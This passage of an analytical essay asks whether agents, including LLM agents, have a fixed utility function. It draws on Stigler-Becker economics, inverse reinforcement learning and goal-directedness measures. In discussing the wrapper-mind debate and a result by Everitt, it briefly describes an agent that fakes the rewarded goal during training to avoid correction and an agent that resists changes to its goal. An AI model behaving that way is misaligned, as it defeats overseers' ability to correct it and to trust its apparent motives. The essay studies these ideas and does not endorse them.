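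The agents also learned. In later tests, those with thirty hours of notes put an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point, compared with 3.5 for new agents. One agent's notes recorded that throwing the rock hard produces extra cubes. When Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of this from its files, the median number of towers it could build in an hour fell from six to two. These results don't show that the agents had played in order to learn, since nobody had told them about the tests and an activity can have benefits that aren't its purpose.

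It is harder to tell why the agents chose their activities. The evidence that they pursued them for their own sake comes from their behaviour and from what they wrote, which another language model rated for signs of play. Cloos and colleagues don't claim to have identified the mechanisms behind this behaviour. The agents had no task, but a file in their workspace described them as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The file included an instruction not to modify it, and its text appeared in the agents' instructions at the start of every session. A defender of the fixed-goal view can therefore say that the agents' fixed goal was to explore, and that bowling and drawing were ways of doing so.

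The deletion experiment suggests a way to test this. If exploration is the goal by which an agent selects activities, then changing that line of the file should predictably change which activities it takes up. Cloos and colleagues ran five agents without the file, and with shorter instructions, and counted the kinds of activity they took up. Such a count can show whether the file affects how varied the agents' behaviour is, but not whether an agent with the file bowls in order to explore or bowls without any further goal.

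### Four things that people call the fixed goal

In all these systems, someone could point to something constant and call it the real goal, but they might mean the designers' aim, the agent's training signal, the rule by which the agent changes, or a goal the agent itself represents.

| System | Designers' aim | Training signal | How the system changes | Goals that it represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
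| Gaven and colleagues | Success at all goals | 1 for achieving the current goal | Reinforcement learning on goals chosen by progress | The current goal; the selector also calculates progress |
| *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* | Success at tasks over a lifetime | Internal reward for the policy, task reward for the outer loop | Both loops make small adjustments | Perhaps none |
| Bolouri and colleagues | Varied and reusable behaviour | Each policy's own reward program | Training, survival rule and new rewards | Perhaps none in the policies |
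| Nachkov and colleagues | Open-ended behaviour | None during the runs | The agent writes notes | The current task, in words |
| Cloos and colleagues | To see what an agent does without a task | None during the runs | The agent writes notes | The current activity, in words |

The mechanistic reading is true only if the agent itself represents the goal. The designers' aim doesn't meet this condition because it is in their heads. A training signal may not meet it either, since it can shape an agent that doesn't represent it, as the total yield shaped the forager that walks between bare trees.

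The rule by which an agent changes is the most tempting candidate, because it really is part of how the agent works and may never change. But an update rule determines what happens next, and a goal determines what would be better. Suppose a forager's favourite food changes every month, from apples to berries, from berries to nuts, and from nuts back to apples. Its rule is perfectly constant. If the rule were aimed at favourites that score higher on some scale f, we would need

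f(berries) > f(apples), f(nuts) > f(berries) and f(apples) > f(nuts),

which is impossible. (A utility function on whole histories still fits the forager, but one fits every deterministic policy.)

Some update rules do climb a scale. In the simplest kind of training, the program changes the agent's parameters θ a little in whichever direction most increases its expected reward J:

θ_new = θ_old + α · ∇J(θ_old),

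where ∇J is the direction of steepest increase and α sets the size of the step. If the steps are small enough, J goes up. But the training program does this calculation, and what it leaves in the agent is a set of parameters. Whether these parameters represent J is a further question, which the formula doesn't settle.

An agent would also treat a goal differently from a mere rule. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent that judges the future by its current utility function will avoid changes that it expects to score badly on that function. The forager with monthly favourites has no such reason to protect its rule. If it learned that someone would permanently fix berries as its favourite, it might not care, or might welcome this in the month when it prefers berries. An agent could adopt a rule as a goal, as a scientist might aim always to follow the evidence. But she would then represent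 the rule as something to live up to, which is more than changing her mind in a regular way.

### Does training produce a single goal?

The systems so far have the structure that their designers gave them, at least in outline. People who expect more advanced machines to have a fixed goal often think that training would produce one even if nobody put it there. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questions this assumption. In the picture nostalgebraist describes, an advanced machine has an outermost process, a "wrapper", containing one permanent goal. The wrapper controls when the machine uses its abilities and for what, and nothing the machine learns can change the goal.

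In nostalgebraist's view, the wrapper adds little to what such a machine can do. A machine that plays chess well does so because it has a routine for winning at chess, and the goal "make as many paper clips as possible" contains no information about how to play it. The same routine could serve many different goals in turn, as people's abilities do. In a later post, nostalgebraist adds that current machine-learning systems mostly lack a wrapper. The exceptions are systems like DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which people deliberately placed inside a search for winning moves, and even AlphaGo plays well without the search.

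The assumption that nostalgebraist describes allows for a machine that only behaves as though it had a wrapper. If utility may depend on anything, this weaker condition is nearly always true. Meeting it is therefore no evidence that the machine's structure includes a wrapper, which is the point in dispute.

Thane Ruthenis argues in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* that training pushes agents towards having a fixed goal. Suppose designers reward a forager for the food it gathers, and at first it sees only apple orchards, where "pick red things" works as well as "get food". If it is then trained in a wood with poisonous red berries, picking red things works badly, so training corrects it. Ruthenis thinks that every substitute for the rewarded goal fails somewhere, so if the environments are varied enough, the only agent that never needs correction is one that explicitly represents the rewarded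 goal and pursues it. Any other goal would sometimes distract the agent, so training would gradually remove that too. He doesn't expect real training to complete this process, and accepts that agents may pass through, or even stop at, a stage where many separate influences guide their decisions in different situations.

A critic who replied to the post points out that this argument conflates how an agent's motivation is organised with what the agent is motivated towards. A forager that wants something other than food could still gather food whenever training requires it, if it understands that doing so avoids correction. In training, it would be indistinguishable from a forager that wants food. If Ruthenis answers that the environments weren't varied enough whenever some other goal survives, his claim becomes true by definition and can't be used to predict the result of any actual training.

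The critic also asks what Ruthenis means by an "outer loop" that points at the rewarded goal. It could be the training process, which does have a fixed criterion, or a decision process inside the agent. We can't infer the second from the first without a reason to think that training copies its criterion into the agent. The critic notes that evolution selected people for leaving descendants without making this the aim of all their planning.

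Ruthenis then offers a better version of the argument. If the world is too varied for any set of habits to cover, an agent must be able to produce new ones as it goes. The mechanism that produces them must be able to overrule the old ones, and training would direct it toward the rewarded goal or something close to it. But he says he is undecided whether this mechanism is a fixed wrapper or arises from many influences acting together. The critic suggests that an agent with many values could use the mechanism when it needs a new habit and then carry on as before. Ruthenis's argument that capable agents need a general ability to adapt is plausible, but it no longer implies that one fixed goal directs that ability.

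Quintin Pope, a researcher who replied to nostalgebraist, thinks a learning system has something like a continuous distribution over possible values, not a single goal or a definite list of goals. This distribution depends strongly on the situation and changes as the system meets new situations. For example, someone may have grown up with values like "don't steal" and "be kind", which aren't enough to decide which charity to support. She considers utilitarianism, the view that she should do whatever produces the most well-being. She could use it to choose a charity, but it also has consequences for stealing, some of which conflict with her older values. She may therefore apply it only to charity, modify it or reject it. Pope thinks moral philosophy is largely this process, and that many kinds of learning system would go through it.

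Pope leaves open what a value is and how a system might contain one, which makes his picture hard to test. His picture is also compatible with a fixed score. The agent that practises boiling eggs literally has a probability distribution over goals that shifts with experience, but it calculates that distribution from a fixed formula. So even if we observed an agent's goals shifting as Pope describes, we would still have to find out what makes them shift. Pope expects that if the competing values inside a system were rational enough, they would agree on a policy that looks like the pursuit of one utility function. As in Bensinger's bargain between the human and the werewolf, the system would arrive at this goal rather than start with it.

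The systems described above bear only partly on this dispute. Gaven and colleagues wrote the fixed score for learning progress themselves, so it doesn't show that training would have produced one. The learned internal rewards count against the simplest form of Ruthenis's argument, since the best reward for reaching a criterion may be a reward for something else. He could reply that the forager's valleys were too similar. In one of the card-playing runs, Bolouri and colleagues saw a policy with broad abilities displace several specialists, much as he might predict, but variety returned when the Planner proposed new rewards. Their survival rule also allows as many goals as there are policies that do best at them, so it isn't the selection by a single reward that he has in mind.

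The models behind Eko come closer to the case he describes, because developers train such models on an enormous range of material. On the island, the agents didn't settle on one objective and pursue it without limit. This is some evidence against a single dominant goal, but thirty hours is a short time, and the agents had read in the file that they get bored easily.

A defender of the fixed-goal view can use that file as evidence. Developers train coding assistants to follow instructions, so perhaps an Eko agent's one goal was to do what its prompt asked, and it bowled and drew because the prompt described someone who would. The agent that Nachkov and colleagues built also changed its tasks when its prompt changed, as this explanation predicts. Following the prompt is a better candidate for the fixed goal than curiosity, since it would also explain why the same model writes reports for one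 user and tidies spreadsheets for another.

But a model could follow prompts the way the well-trained rat runs through its maze, without representing "do what the prompt asks" as a goal. A utility function fitted to the model's choices wouldn't distinguish a model that represents this goal from one that doesn't, if both make the same choices. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find a representation of the goal inside the model, alter it, and see whether the activities the model chooses change accordingly.

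## When does the fixed utility function tell us nothing?

A fixed utility function tells us nothing about an agent if it would fit whatever the agent did. An informative function must rule out some behaviour and let us predict choices that weren't used to construct it. If a chess program plays to win, we can predict that it will usually take an undefended queen, even in a position it has never encountered. The function that gives 1 to every history in which the agent follows its policy allows no such prediction. Many of the functions that a defender of the fixed-goal claim might propose lie between these two.

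### Three functions for the forager

The trees bear fruit with probability p. The forager compares only the day's expected yields, so it starts with apples if p is above 0.5 and with berries if p is below 0.5.

Suppose we have watched the forager only with p at 0.6. It tried apples, found none and switched to berries. Maximizing total yield over the three days explains this well, since trying apples is worth 2.2 and picking berries every day only 1.5. Once the trees turn out to be bare, only berries are left. We might conclude that the forager's fixed goal was to gather as much food as possible in three days.

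If the forager maximized total yield, it would also try apples at p = 0.4, because trying them is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, compared with 1.5 for picking berries all three days. In fact it picks berries, so total yield doesn't explain its choice. The forager ignores what it could learn by trying apples. If it finds fruit, it can come back on the next two days, and if it finds none, it loses only one day's berries.

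A defender could reply that the forager is impatient. Let each day count d times as much as the day before, where d is less than 1. Trying apples is then better than picking berries every day by

p − 0.5 + 0.5p(d + d²).

The part before the second plus sign is the expected gain or loss on the first day. The rest is the value of learning, because with probability p the forager finds trees that give it an extra 0.5 units on each later day. At p = 0.4, the whole expression is negative if d + d² is below 0.5, so d must be below about 0.37. Setting d = 0.3 therefore fits the forager's choices at both p = 0.6 and p = 0.4. But at p = 0.49, the same d makes trying apples worth 0.78 and picking berries worth 0.70, and the forager still picks berries.

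| Fixed function | p = 0.6 (forager tries apples) | p = 0.4 (forager picks berries) | p = 0.49 (forager picks berries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total yield | Apples 2.2, berries 1.5: fits | Apples 1.8, berries 1.5: fails | Apples 1.98, berries 1.5: fails |
| Yield discounted by 0.3 a day | Apples 0.91, berries 0.70: fits | Apples 0.67, berries 0.70: fits | Apples 0.78, berries 0.70: fails |
| 1 for following the policy | Apples 1, berries 0: fits | Apples 0, berries 1: fits | Apples 0, berries 1: fits |

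With a smaller discount factor d, the function still fails when p is close enough to 0.5, because learning has some value as long as d is positive. If d is 0, later days don't count, so the forager has no reason to switch to berries on the second morning. "Today's yield" fits all its choices, but it means Monday's yield on Monday and Tuesday's on Tuesday. So the forager, like the consumer in Strotz's model, has a fixed formula for choosing but not a fixed utility function over outcomes.

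The function in the last row never fails, but its entries for 0.4 and 0.49 don't follow from its entry for 0.6, so we could fill them in only by watching the forager or learning its rule. Total yield fails at 0.4, but it is more useful because that failure shows that the forager puts no value on what it might learn.

### Five conditions

A fixed utility function can be uninformative for several reasons:

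1. It refers to the agent's own actions or current goals.
2. Someone fitted it after the behaviour, and it predicts no further choice.
3. Writing it down takes as much information as writing down the learning rule.
4. Rival functions fit equally well and disagree about new situations.
5. We have to rewrite it whenever we vary the agent's learning history.

A utility function can refer to the agent's own actions and still be informative if we can describe those actions without knowing what the agent will choose. For example, the student's rule against lying to her friends is about her own actions, and it rules out some jobs. The problem arises when a function identifies actions only as the ones the agent's policy prescribes, or goals only as whatever the agent now wants. Suppose a defender says that the musician always wanted to own the instrument she prefers. If this means only that she chooses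 by her current preferences, it would have been true whatever she chose. If it describes a real aim, she should welcome any change that makes her preferences easier to satisfy, and try to make herself prefer the cheapest instrument in the shop. Nothing suggests that she would, so the defender's statement is either empty or probably false.

Fitting a function to past behaviour is also harmless in itself. Astronomers fit an orbit to past observations and then predict where the planet will be next month. The function that ranks the violin above the guitar in histories without concerts, and below it in histories with them, fits both of the musician's trades. But it implies nothing about what she would pay for a cello, or whether a month of violin recitals would change her mind again. We also chose her scores, $20 for the violin and $30 for the guitar, after the fact, but from them we can predict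 that she would refuse to swap if the dealer charged $15.

The amount of information matters because a description that contains the learning rule is no better for predicting behavior than the rule alone. The table of the forager's histories had 16 entries for a season of three days, and for thirty days it would have more than two billion. We can shorten it to "1 if the forager follows its rule, 0 otherwise", but then we have to state the rule, and anyone who knows the rule can already predict what the forager will do. By contrast, someone who knows chess can state the goal of winning in one word, while a list of a strong program's moves in every position would be enormous.

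Rival utility functions are a problem only if they imply different choices. Two functions that differ only in their zero point and unit always imply the same choices. Total yield and discounted yield imply the same choice for the forager at 0.6 but different choices at 0.4. If we know only that the forager maximises one of them, we can't predict what it will do at 0.4.

Rewriting the function is the hardest fault to notice, because each version may fit perfectly. For example, total yield can be rewritten to work for every value of p by counting a day of berries as 1 and a day of apples as 4/3, when by weight it should be 2. Trying apples is then worth 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p, and picking berries for three days is worth 3. Trying apples is therefore worth more exactly when p is above 0.5, as the forager's rule requires.

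But if the forager arrives a day late and has only two days, an apple day has to count as 3/2 to give the same result, and in a four-day season it has to count as 5/4. A mistake can also change the value required. Suppose p is 0.55 and the forager picks berries by mistake on the first of three days. Its rule leads it to try apples on the second, but if an apple day counts as 4/3, trying apples is worth only 1.92, while two more days of berries are worth 2. To make the utility function fit the forager's behavior, we would have to say that the mistake gave it a stronger taste for apples. The effective utility function of the robot that asks what its owner wants needs no such changes, because it already covers both of the clerk's possible answers.

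Only the failure to predict further choices is enough by itself to show that the function tells us nothing. The other conditions explain why a function fails to predict, or why its predictions come from something else, such as the rule we used to write it. They also come in degrees, so a function we have to rewrite every ten years may be very useful between rewrites.

None of the conditions requires the function to be something in the agent's head. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that preferences defined purely by behaviour can still causally explain it, for example when different inner mechanisms could produce the same preferences, or when the environment is an important cause of what people do. The forager that calculates and the one that follows a list of instructions both stop looking for apples after an empty day, and a preference for berries over nothing may explain the change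 in both.

### Fixed tastes and growing skills

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that tastes are stable over time and similar among people. When someone's behaviour changes, economists should therefore look for a change in prices or incomes rather than in tastes. They say that nobody can prove this directly, and that we should judge it by how useful its explanations are.

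In their theory, people don't want market goods for their own sake. They combine goods with time and skill to produce the things they do want, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. A music lover wants music appreciation, M, and other commodities, Z. Her utility function U(M, Z) never changes. How much appreciation she produces depends on the time t that she spends on music and on her "music capital" S:

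M = M(t, S).

Music capital is the training and experience that make an hour of listening more rewarding. It grows with a listener's education and with everything she has already heard. She produces music appreciation herself, and its shadow price is her cost of producing one more unit. As her capital grows, each hour of listening produces more appreciation, so the shadow price falls and she consumes more. Alfred Marshall wrote that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become, but according to Stigler and Becker, his taste stays the same and he gets better at listening.

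Suppose an hour of her time is worth $20. As a beginner, she listens for ten hours a month and gets one unit of appreciation from each hour. After a year of concerts she gets two units from each hour, so the price of a unit falls from $20 to $10. If the lower price leads her to triple her monthly consumption to 30 units, she listens for 15 hours. If she raises it only by half, to 15 units, she listens for 7.5 hours. So Stigler and Becker predict that the time people spend on music is more likely to grow with exposure if their demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning that it responds strongly to its price. They also expect the habit to be stronger in the young, since an hour of listening builds capital that a young person can use for more years.

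For heroin, Stigler and Becker reverse the sign, so each dose reduces the capital with which the user produces the euphoria he wants. The price of euphoria therefore rises and he consumes less of it. But if his demand is inelastic, he needs more heroin to produce even this smaller amount. They infer that a tax would reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods by relatively little, and the use of beneficially addictive ones by much more.

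Under this approach, we could say that the musician always wanted appreciation and that the concerts made her better at getting it from a guitar. Her scores would then measure how much appreciation, in dollars, each instrument gives her. Suppose again that someone offers her free tickets and she knows how the concerts will affect her. If her taste for appreciation is fixed, she should go, because she will then get more of it from the guitar than she now gets from the violin, even after paying for the swap. A realistic musician whose tastes are about to change stays at home, as we saw. So if she refuses the tickets, the fixed taste doesn't explain her behaviour. If she accepts, the evidence is weaker, because a hedonistic musician with changing tastes would accept too.

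Stigler and Becker would probably not accept impatience as an explanation of the forager. They hold that stable preferences, applied consistently, imply no discounting of the future, and they know of no significant behaviour that such discounting has helped explain. They would look instead for a hidden risk in waiting, perhaps that the forager has only a 30% chance of surviving each night. This produces the same numbers as a discount factor of 0.3, so it also fails at p = 0.49, but we could check it separately by counting how many foragers survive the night.

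### Can hidden variables absorb any data?

Nobody can count music capital in this way, and critics have focused on that. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, argues that stable preferences can explain any sequence of choices after the fact if we make the preferences complex enough. When behaviour changes, we look for something else that changed at the same time and add it to the utility function. If we find nothing, we can assume that an unobservable factor changed. Jacobs suggests that human capital, as Stigler and Becker use it, is a prime example of such a factor.

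Jacobs reports two further criticisms of the theory. Tyler Cowen wrote in 1989 that changes in people's ability to produce commodities may be just as arbitrary as changes in taste. For instance, claiming that listening makes music more relaxing is not very different from claiming that it changes the taste for music. Joel Sobel added in 2005 that the modeller can freely choose the levels of human capital, how it produces commodities, and even what the commodities are. Jacobs concludes that the theory in its pure form is practically irrefutable and no better than the claim that tastes change arbitrarily.

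The editor of the journal that published the theory raised a similar worry in a letter to Stigler and Becker in April 1976, quoted in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: George Stigler through Gary Becker's Eyes* (Freedman, 2016). The editor thought the section on advertising was the most interesting, but complained that the sections on addiction, habits and fads didn't appear to generate any hypotheses that could be refuted even in principle.

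This criticism seems too harsh for the published article, which does connect addiction with responses to price. But one of its suggestions weakens the connection. Stigler and Becker say that if we don't know whether an addiction is beneficial or harmful, we can use the elasticity of demand to find out. Suppose people spend more and more time on a new hobby. If their demand is elastic, we conclude that the hobby builds capital, and if it is inelastic, that the hobby destroys capital. Either result fits the theory, so the elasticity can't also test it. For that, we would need separate evidence about whether time spent on the hobby makes people better at enjoying it.

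The same is true of explanations by changing tastes. Economists often complain that differences in preferences "explain everything and therefore nothing". In *Stigler–Becker versus Myers–Briggs*, Caplan (2003) replies that this is correct only if no empirical evidence exists to constrain such explanations. Personality tests are one possible source of evidence. For the musician, we could test how well she hears the difference between two guitars before and after the concerts. If she got better at telling them apart and her score for the guitar rose with that ability, growing skill would be a plausible explanation. If she got no better, a defender of the fixed utility function could still say that she had acquired some other kind of capital, but we could then fairly ask how anyone could detect it.

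Becker and Kevin Murphy later developed the approach into a theory of rational addiction, which makes a more definite prediction. If addicts look ahead, their consumption today should respond to future prices. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* calls the earlier evidence for this very fragile and proposes a better test, using cigarette tax increases that American states had enacted but not yet put into effect. Smokers cut their consumption when they faced such an increase.

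This is evidence that smokers look ahead, but people can look ahead without having fixed tastes. In Hammond's example, the sophisticated chooser expects the drug to change what he wants. If he learns that its price will soon rise, he has another reason not to start, because he foresees that he will keep buying it.

The usual statistical test for rational addiction also gives false positives. *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction* (Auld and Grootendorst, 2004) showed that, when applied to aggregate data, the test makes milk, eggs and oranges look rationally addictive. One cause is that consumption in one period closely resembles consumption in the next, for whatever reason. With a different way of estimating the model, milk looks habit-forming without any sign of foresight, while cigarettes still fit the theory. *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (Rogeberg, 2004) nevertheless calls theories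 of rational addiction empirically unfalsifiable. That is too strong, because their prediction about future prices could have turned out false. The criticism is fairer when applied to the claim that a fixed utility function lies behind the addict's behaviour, since his response to prices doesn't show whether his tastes or his hidden capital changed.

### Why behaviour doesn't determine utility

Jacobs points out that because we can't observe preferences, we can test whether they are stable only if we assume that people choose rationally, and we can test whether people choose rationally only if we assume that their preferences are stable. When the musician's two trades conflict, either her tastes changed or she made a mistake. Machine learning researchers face the same difficulty when they try to infer an agent's goal from its behavior.

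Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with the easier case, in which the agent's behaviour is optimal. A reward function fits if the agent could never gain by departing from its policy once and then returning to it. Many reward functions pass this test, including a reward of 0 for everything, which makes all policies equally good. To choose among the rest, Ng and Russell prefer rewards under which departures from the policy are clearly worse, and they penalise large rewards. They treat these as reasonable ways to pick one function, but the behaviour is not evidence for that function over the others that pass.

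The forager at p = 0.6 illustrates the problem. Suppose a day of berries is worth 1, a day of apples is worth a, and the forager maximises the total. Trying apples is worth 0.6 × 3a + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8a + 0.8, and picking berries is worth 3, so the forager's choice to try apples fits every a above about 1.22. But values in this range can predict different behaviour at p = 0.3. If a is 2, trying apples is worth 3.2 and the forager should try them, while if a is 1.5, trying apples is worth 2.75 and it should pick berries. More observations would narrow the range, but only if we keep assuming that the forager plans perfectly for its total.

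Without that assumption, even complete knowledge of the agent's policy isn't enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a pair: a reward function, and a planner that turns rewards into behaviour. Different pairs can produce exactly the same policy. For the forager, they include these:

| What the forager wants | How it chooses |
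|---|---|
| Food | It compares today's expected yields and ignores what it could learn |
| To do what its rule prescribes | Perfectly |
| To do anything except what its rule prescribes | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | It follows its rule regardless of reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in general, we can't settle the matter by choosing the simplest pair. Once we have written down the forager's rule, we need only a few more words to state any of the last three pairs, so they are about as simple as any pair that produces this policy could be. The first pair, which most of us would choose, has no such advantage and may even be more complex, because it has to specify both a goal and a particular weakness in how the forager pursues it.

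These pairs predict the same behaviour for the forager as it is now, but they differ on what would help it and what it would do if someone improved its planning. With better planning, a forager that wants food would start trying apples at p = 0.4, while one that wants to follow its rule would keep picking berries. Experiments on the agent's planning could therefore distinguish the pairs, but only if we can tell which part of the agent does the planning. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need further assumptions about what the agent wants or how it goes wrong, and that neither its behaviour nor a preference for simplicity can supply them. In practice we take such assumptions from our knowledge of people and animals. For example, we usually assume that someone who eats every day isn't trying to starve.

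### When a goal is the best way to predict an agent

Simplicity may still help us judge whether an agent is goal-directed. Shah argued that maximising some utility function can't by itself show that an agent is goal-directed, because every policy does so. Ronny Fernandez accepts this but thinks an agent is goal-directed if the *best* way to predict it is to model it as maximising expected utility, with a particular utility function and particular beliefs.

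He gives two senses of "best". One concerns effort. We could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is usually much easier to ask what we would do in its position if we wanted to win. The other concerns the length of the description, such as a program that predicts the behaviour. For Shah's twitching robot, one program could just print "twitch" repeatedly. Another could model the whole world, consider every way the robot could move, and select the movement that scores highest on a function that gives 1 to the actual twitches. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so the robot isn't goal-directed, although it maximises a utility function perfectly.

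Both senses depend partly on us, because what we find easiest to predict depends on what we know, and the length of a program depends on the programming language we choose. Fernandez answers that people have fairly similar abilities, and that changing the language changes the comparison by at most a constant. That constant can matter for something as simple as the forager, whose rule fits in one sentence.

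Shah replied that an argument about dangerous AI that uses this definition would also apply to harmless machines. Many of his relatives predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, but they needn't worry about laptops taking over the world. If "best" means the best model a particular person has, whether a machine meets the definition may depend more on that person's ignorance than on the machine. A defender can answer that a mouse is goal-directed but harmless, and that the danger grows with how well a thing pursues its goals. Fernandez also expects that most systems more intelligent than we are will be best modelled as maximisers, or something close to it. This is an empirical prediction, and it doesn't follow from the theorem that every policy fits some utility function.

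Even if Fernandez's account of goal-directedness is right, it gives limited support to the fixed-goal claim. The shortest useful description of the forager includes a goal for each day, the food with the higher expected yield, but no function that stays fixed for the season. The musician's description would include her scores, how concerts change them, and the rule that she swaps when the gain is greater than the price. Both descriptions explain behaviour by goals, so both agents can be goal-directed in roughly his sense. A defender of the fixed-goal claim would have to show that a single function for the whole history predicts their choices better than these descriptions do, or equally well with less information.

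### Stating one's own preferences

A defender might stop claiming that utility functions predict behavior and say that we also use them to state what we want. For example, a utilitarian can write that the value of a world is the sum of everyone's happiness. This may poorly predict what she does on Saturday, when she could raise money for charity but goes to the beach. It still clearly states what she thinks is good, and other people can ask what it implies.

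Such a statement can also help its author. Suppose the student, now a lawyer, is choosing between two jobs. In the first she would help 40 patients and have 100 evenings at home each year, and in the second, 60 patients and 30 evenings. She writes that helping a patient matters as much to her as three evenings at home. By this standard the first job is worth 3 × 40 + 100 = 220 and the second 3 × 60 + 30 = 210, but she finds that she wants the second.

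Her function predicted the wrong choice, but she can still use it to examine her preferences. She may take the first job after deciding that she was about to neglect her family. Or she may decide that three evenings per patient was too low, since the second job comes out ahead at anything above 3.5. She could not have learned either of these things from "I want whatever I choose", because by that standard neither job would have been a mistake.

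For this purpose, her function doesn't have to fit her past or stay the same. At twenty she wanted her parents' approval and would have written a different function. At sixty she may give the evenings more weight, and the function she wrote at thirty will then be a record of what she wanted at that age.

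## How can one measure whether a fixed utility function explains behaviour?

We can measure whether a fixed utility function explains an agent's behaviour by checking how much behaviour the function rules out and how well it predicts choices it wasn't fitted to. Economists and AI researchers have developed several such measures, most of which test whether an agent has a goal at all or whether its choices are consistent with each other. An agent that changes its goals as it learns can therefore get a misleading score.

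### Selten's index

Economists often test whether any utility function could explain what a household bought. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) describes the usual condition. A household that buys one basket when it could have afforded another reveals that it likes the first at least as much. If such comparisons rank basket X at least as high as basket Y, the household must never buy Y at prices where X would have been cheaper. Sydney Afriat proved that a utility function that favours having more fits the purchases if and only if they meet this condition.

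But a household may pass because it hardly had a chance to fail. If its income rises a lot every year while prices barely change, it can always afford its old baskets, so its purchases can't contradict each other. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed an index that corrects for this:

index = r − a,

where r is the share of observations that a theory gets right and a is the share of possible behaviour that it allows. A theory that allows everything has r = 1 and a = 1, so it scores 0.

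Suppose we test 100 foragers in three-day seasons with p at 0.4, 0.49 and 0.6, and record whether each forager tries apples (A) or berries (B) first in each season, which gives eight possible patterns. Eighty foragers choose B, B, A, like the forager in the earlier sections. Ten choose A, A, A, and ten choose A, B, B.

| Theory | Patterns it allows | r | a | r − a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forager maximises total yield by weight | AAA | 0.10 | 0.125 | −0.025 |
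| It maximises a total in which an apple day has some fixed value | BBB, BBA, BAA, AAA | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| It picks the food with the higher expected yield today | BBA | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.675 |
| It maximises a function that gives 1 for following its policy | All eight | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second theory gets more foragers right than the third but has a lower index, because it would also have fitted three other patterns. If we varied the length of the season, the value needed for an apple day would change too, so no fixed value would fit the 80 foragers and the second theory's r would fall to 0.10.

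### Household spending

In *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) applied Selten's index to household spending data from a large survey of Spanish consumers. They wanted to know whether a high pass rate is a success for economic theory or a sign that almost any behaviour would pass. They found that the index can radically change how well the theory appears to perform.

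Demuynck (2015), in *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success*, gives figures for 671 Spanish households, each observed for eight quarters. All of them bought tobacco in every quarter. To estimate a, he had a computer spend each household's budget at random 1,000 times, at the prices it had faced, and counted how often the result passed. He reports both r − a and r/a, from which we can work out the two shares:

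| Theory | Households that pass | Random spending that passes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One utility function for each quarter's purchases, with no planning between quarters | 92% | 91% | 0.012 |
| One utility function, with spending planned across quarters | 0.15% (one household) | 0.02% | 0.001 |
| The same, but utility also depends on last quarter's tobacco | 26% | 23% | 0.033 |
| The same, but utility depends on a stock of past tobacco that wears off | 53% | 38% | 0.151 |

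Nearly all these households passed, but this is weak evidence that their tastes stayed fixed for two years, because random spending passes almost as often and the 95% confidence interval for the index, from −0.008 to 0.033, includes zero. A household whose tastes changed halfway through could easily have passed too.

The last theory, Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, does clearly better than chance, with an interval from 0.113 to 0.188. Unlike music capital, its stock of past smoking is calculated from recorded purchases, and only the rate at which the stock wears off can be adjusted to fit. The theory could therefore fail, and it did for nearly half the households. Where it succeeds, the index can't show whether past smoking changes what people get from a cigarette or how much they want one.

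### Agents and devices

Selten's index compares a theory with random behaviour, whereas *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares explanations that involve a goal with explanations that don't. In the paper's experiments, a triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A *device* reacts to the cell in front of it and its own last move, for example by turning right whenever it meets a wall. An *agent* heads for one of the balloons, with some chance of a wrong move at each step.

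An observer starts by giving the two kinds of explanation equal probability, then updates by Bayes' rule. Each score below is the negative logarithm of the probability of the triangle's path under one explanation, so a lower score is better.

| Path | Device | Agent with one goal | Agent that may switch goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | – |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | – |
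| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | – |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns and goes to another | 64.5 | 92.1 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | – |

The fourth path matters most for the fixed-goal claim. An observer who considers only agents with a single goal would conclude that the triangle is a device, because most of its moves look like mistakes whichever balloon is assumed to be the goal. An agent that can switch goals is about 7 × 10²⁶ times as likely to produce this path as an agent with one goal. In the switching model, the probability of a change of goal at step t is 1/(t + 1), so allowing for switches worsens the fit only slightly if the agent never switches.

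This result depends on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues chose the four balloons in advance, and a defender could add "approach the first balloon, then go to the second" as a fifth goal. A fixed goal would then fit the whole path. A fair test would also include the other itineraries the defender might have proposed. With 1,000 equally likely itineraries, the right one starts with a probability of 1/1,000, which adds only about 7 to its score. On a single path, a fixed itinerary may therefore do about as well as a change of goal.

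A second run would better separate these explanations. If the triangle has a fixed itinerary, it should approach the first balloon again before going to the second, even from a new starting point. If it gave up the first balloon for good, it should go straight to the second. The switching model makes only a weak prediction here because it treats every change as random. A model of how the triangle learns could do better by predicting when the triangle will switch goals and which goal it will switch to.

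### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a utility function helps us predict an agent's decisions. An agent can pursue a goal badly, so they need a prediction for every level of competence. For each level of expected utility that an agent could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. In the simplest case, this policy π_β chooses an option d with probability proportional to

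exp(β · expected utility of d).

If β is 0, it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best option. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever β predicts the agent best:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(D) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

The sum runs over the agent's decisions D, n_D is the number of options in D, and π_β(D) is the model's probability for the option the agent took. The score therefore measures the model's improvement over random guessing.

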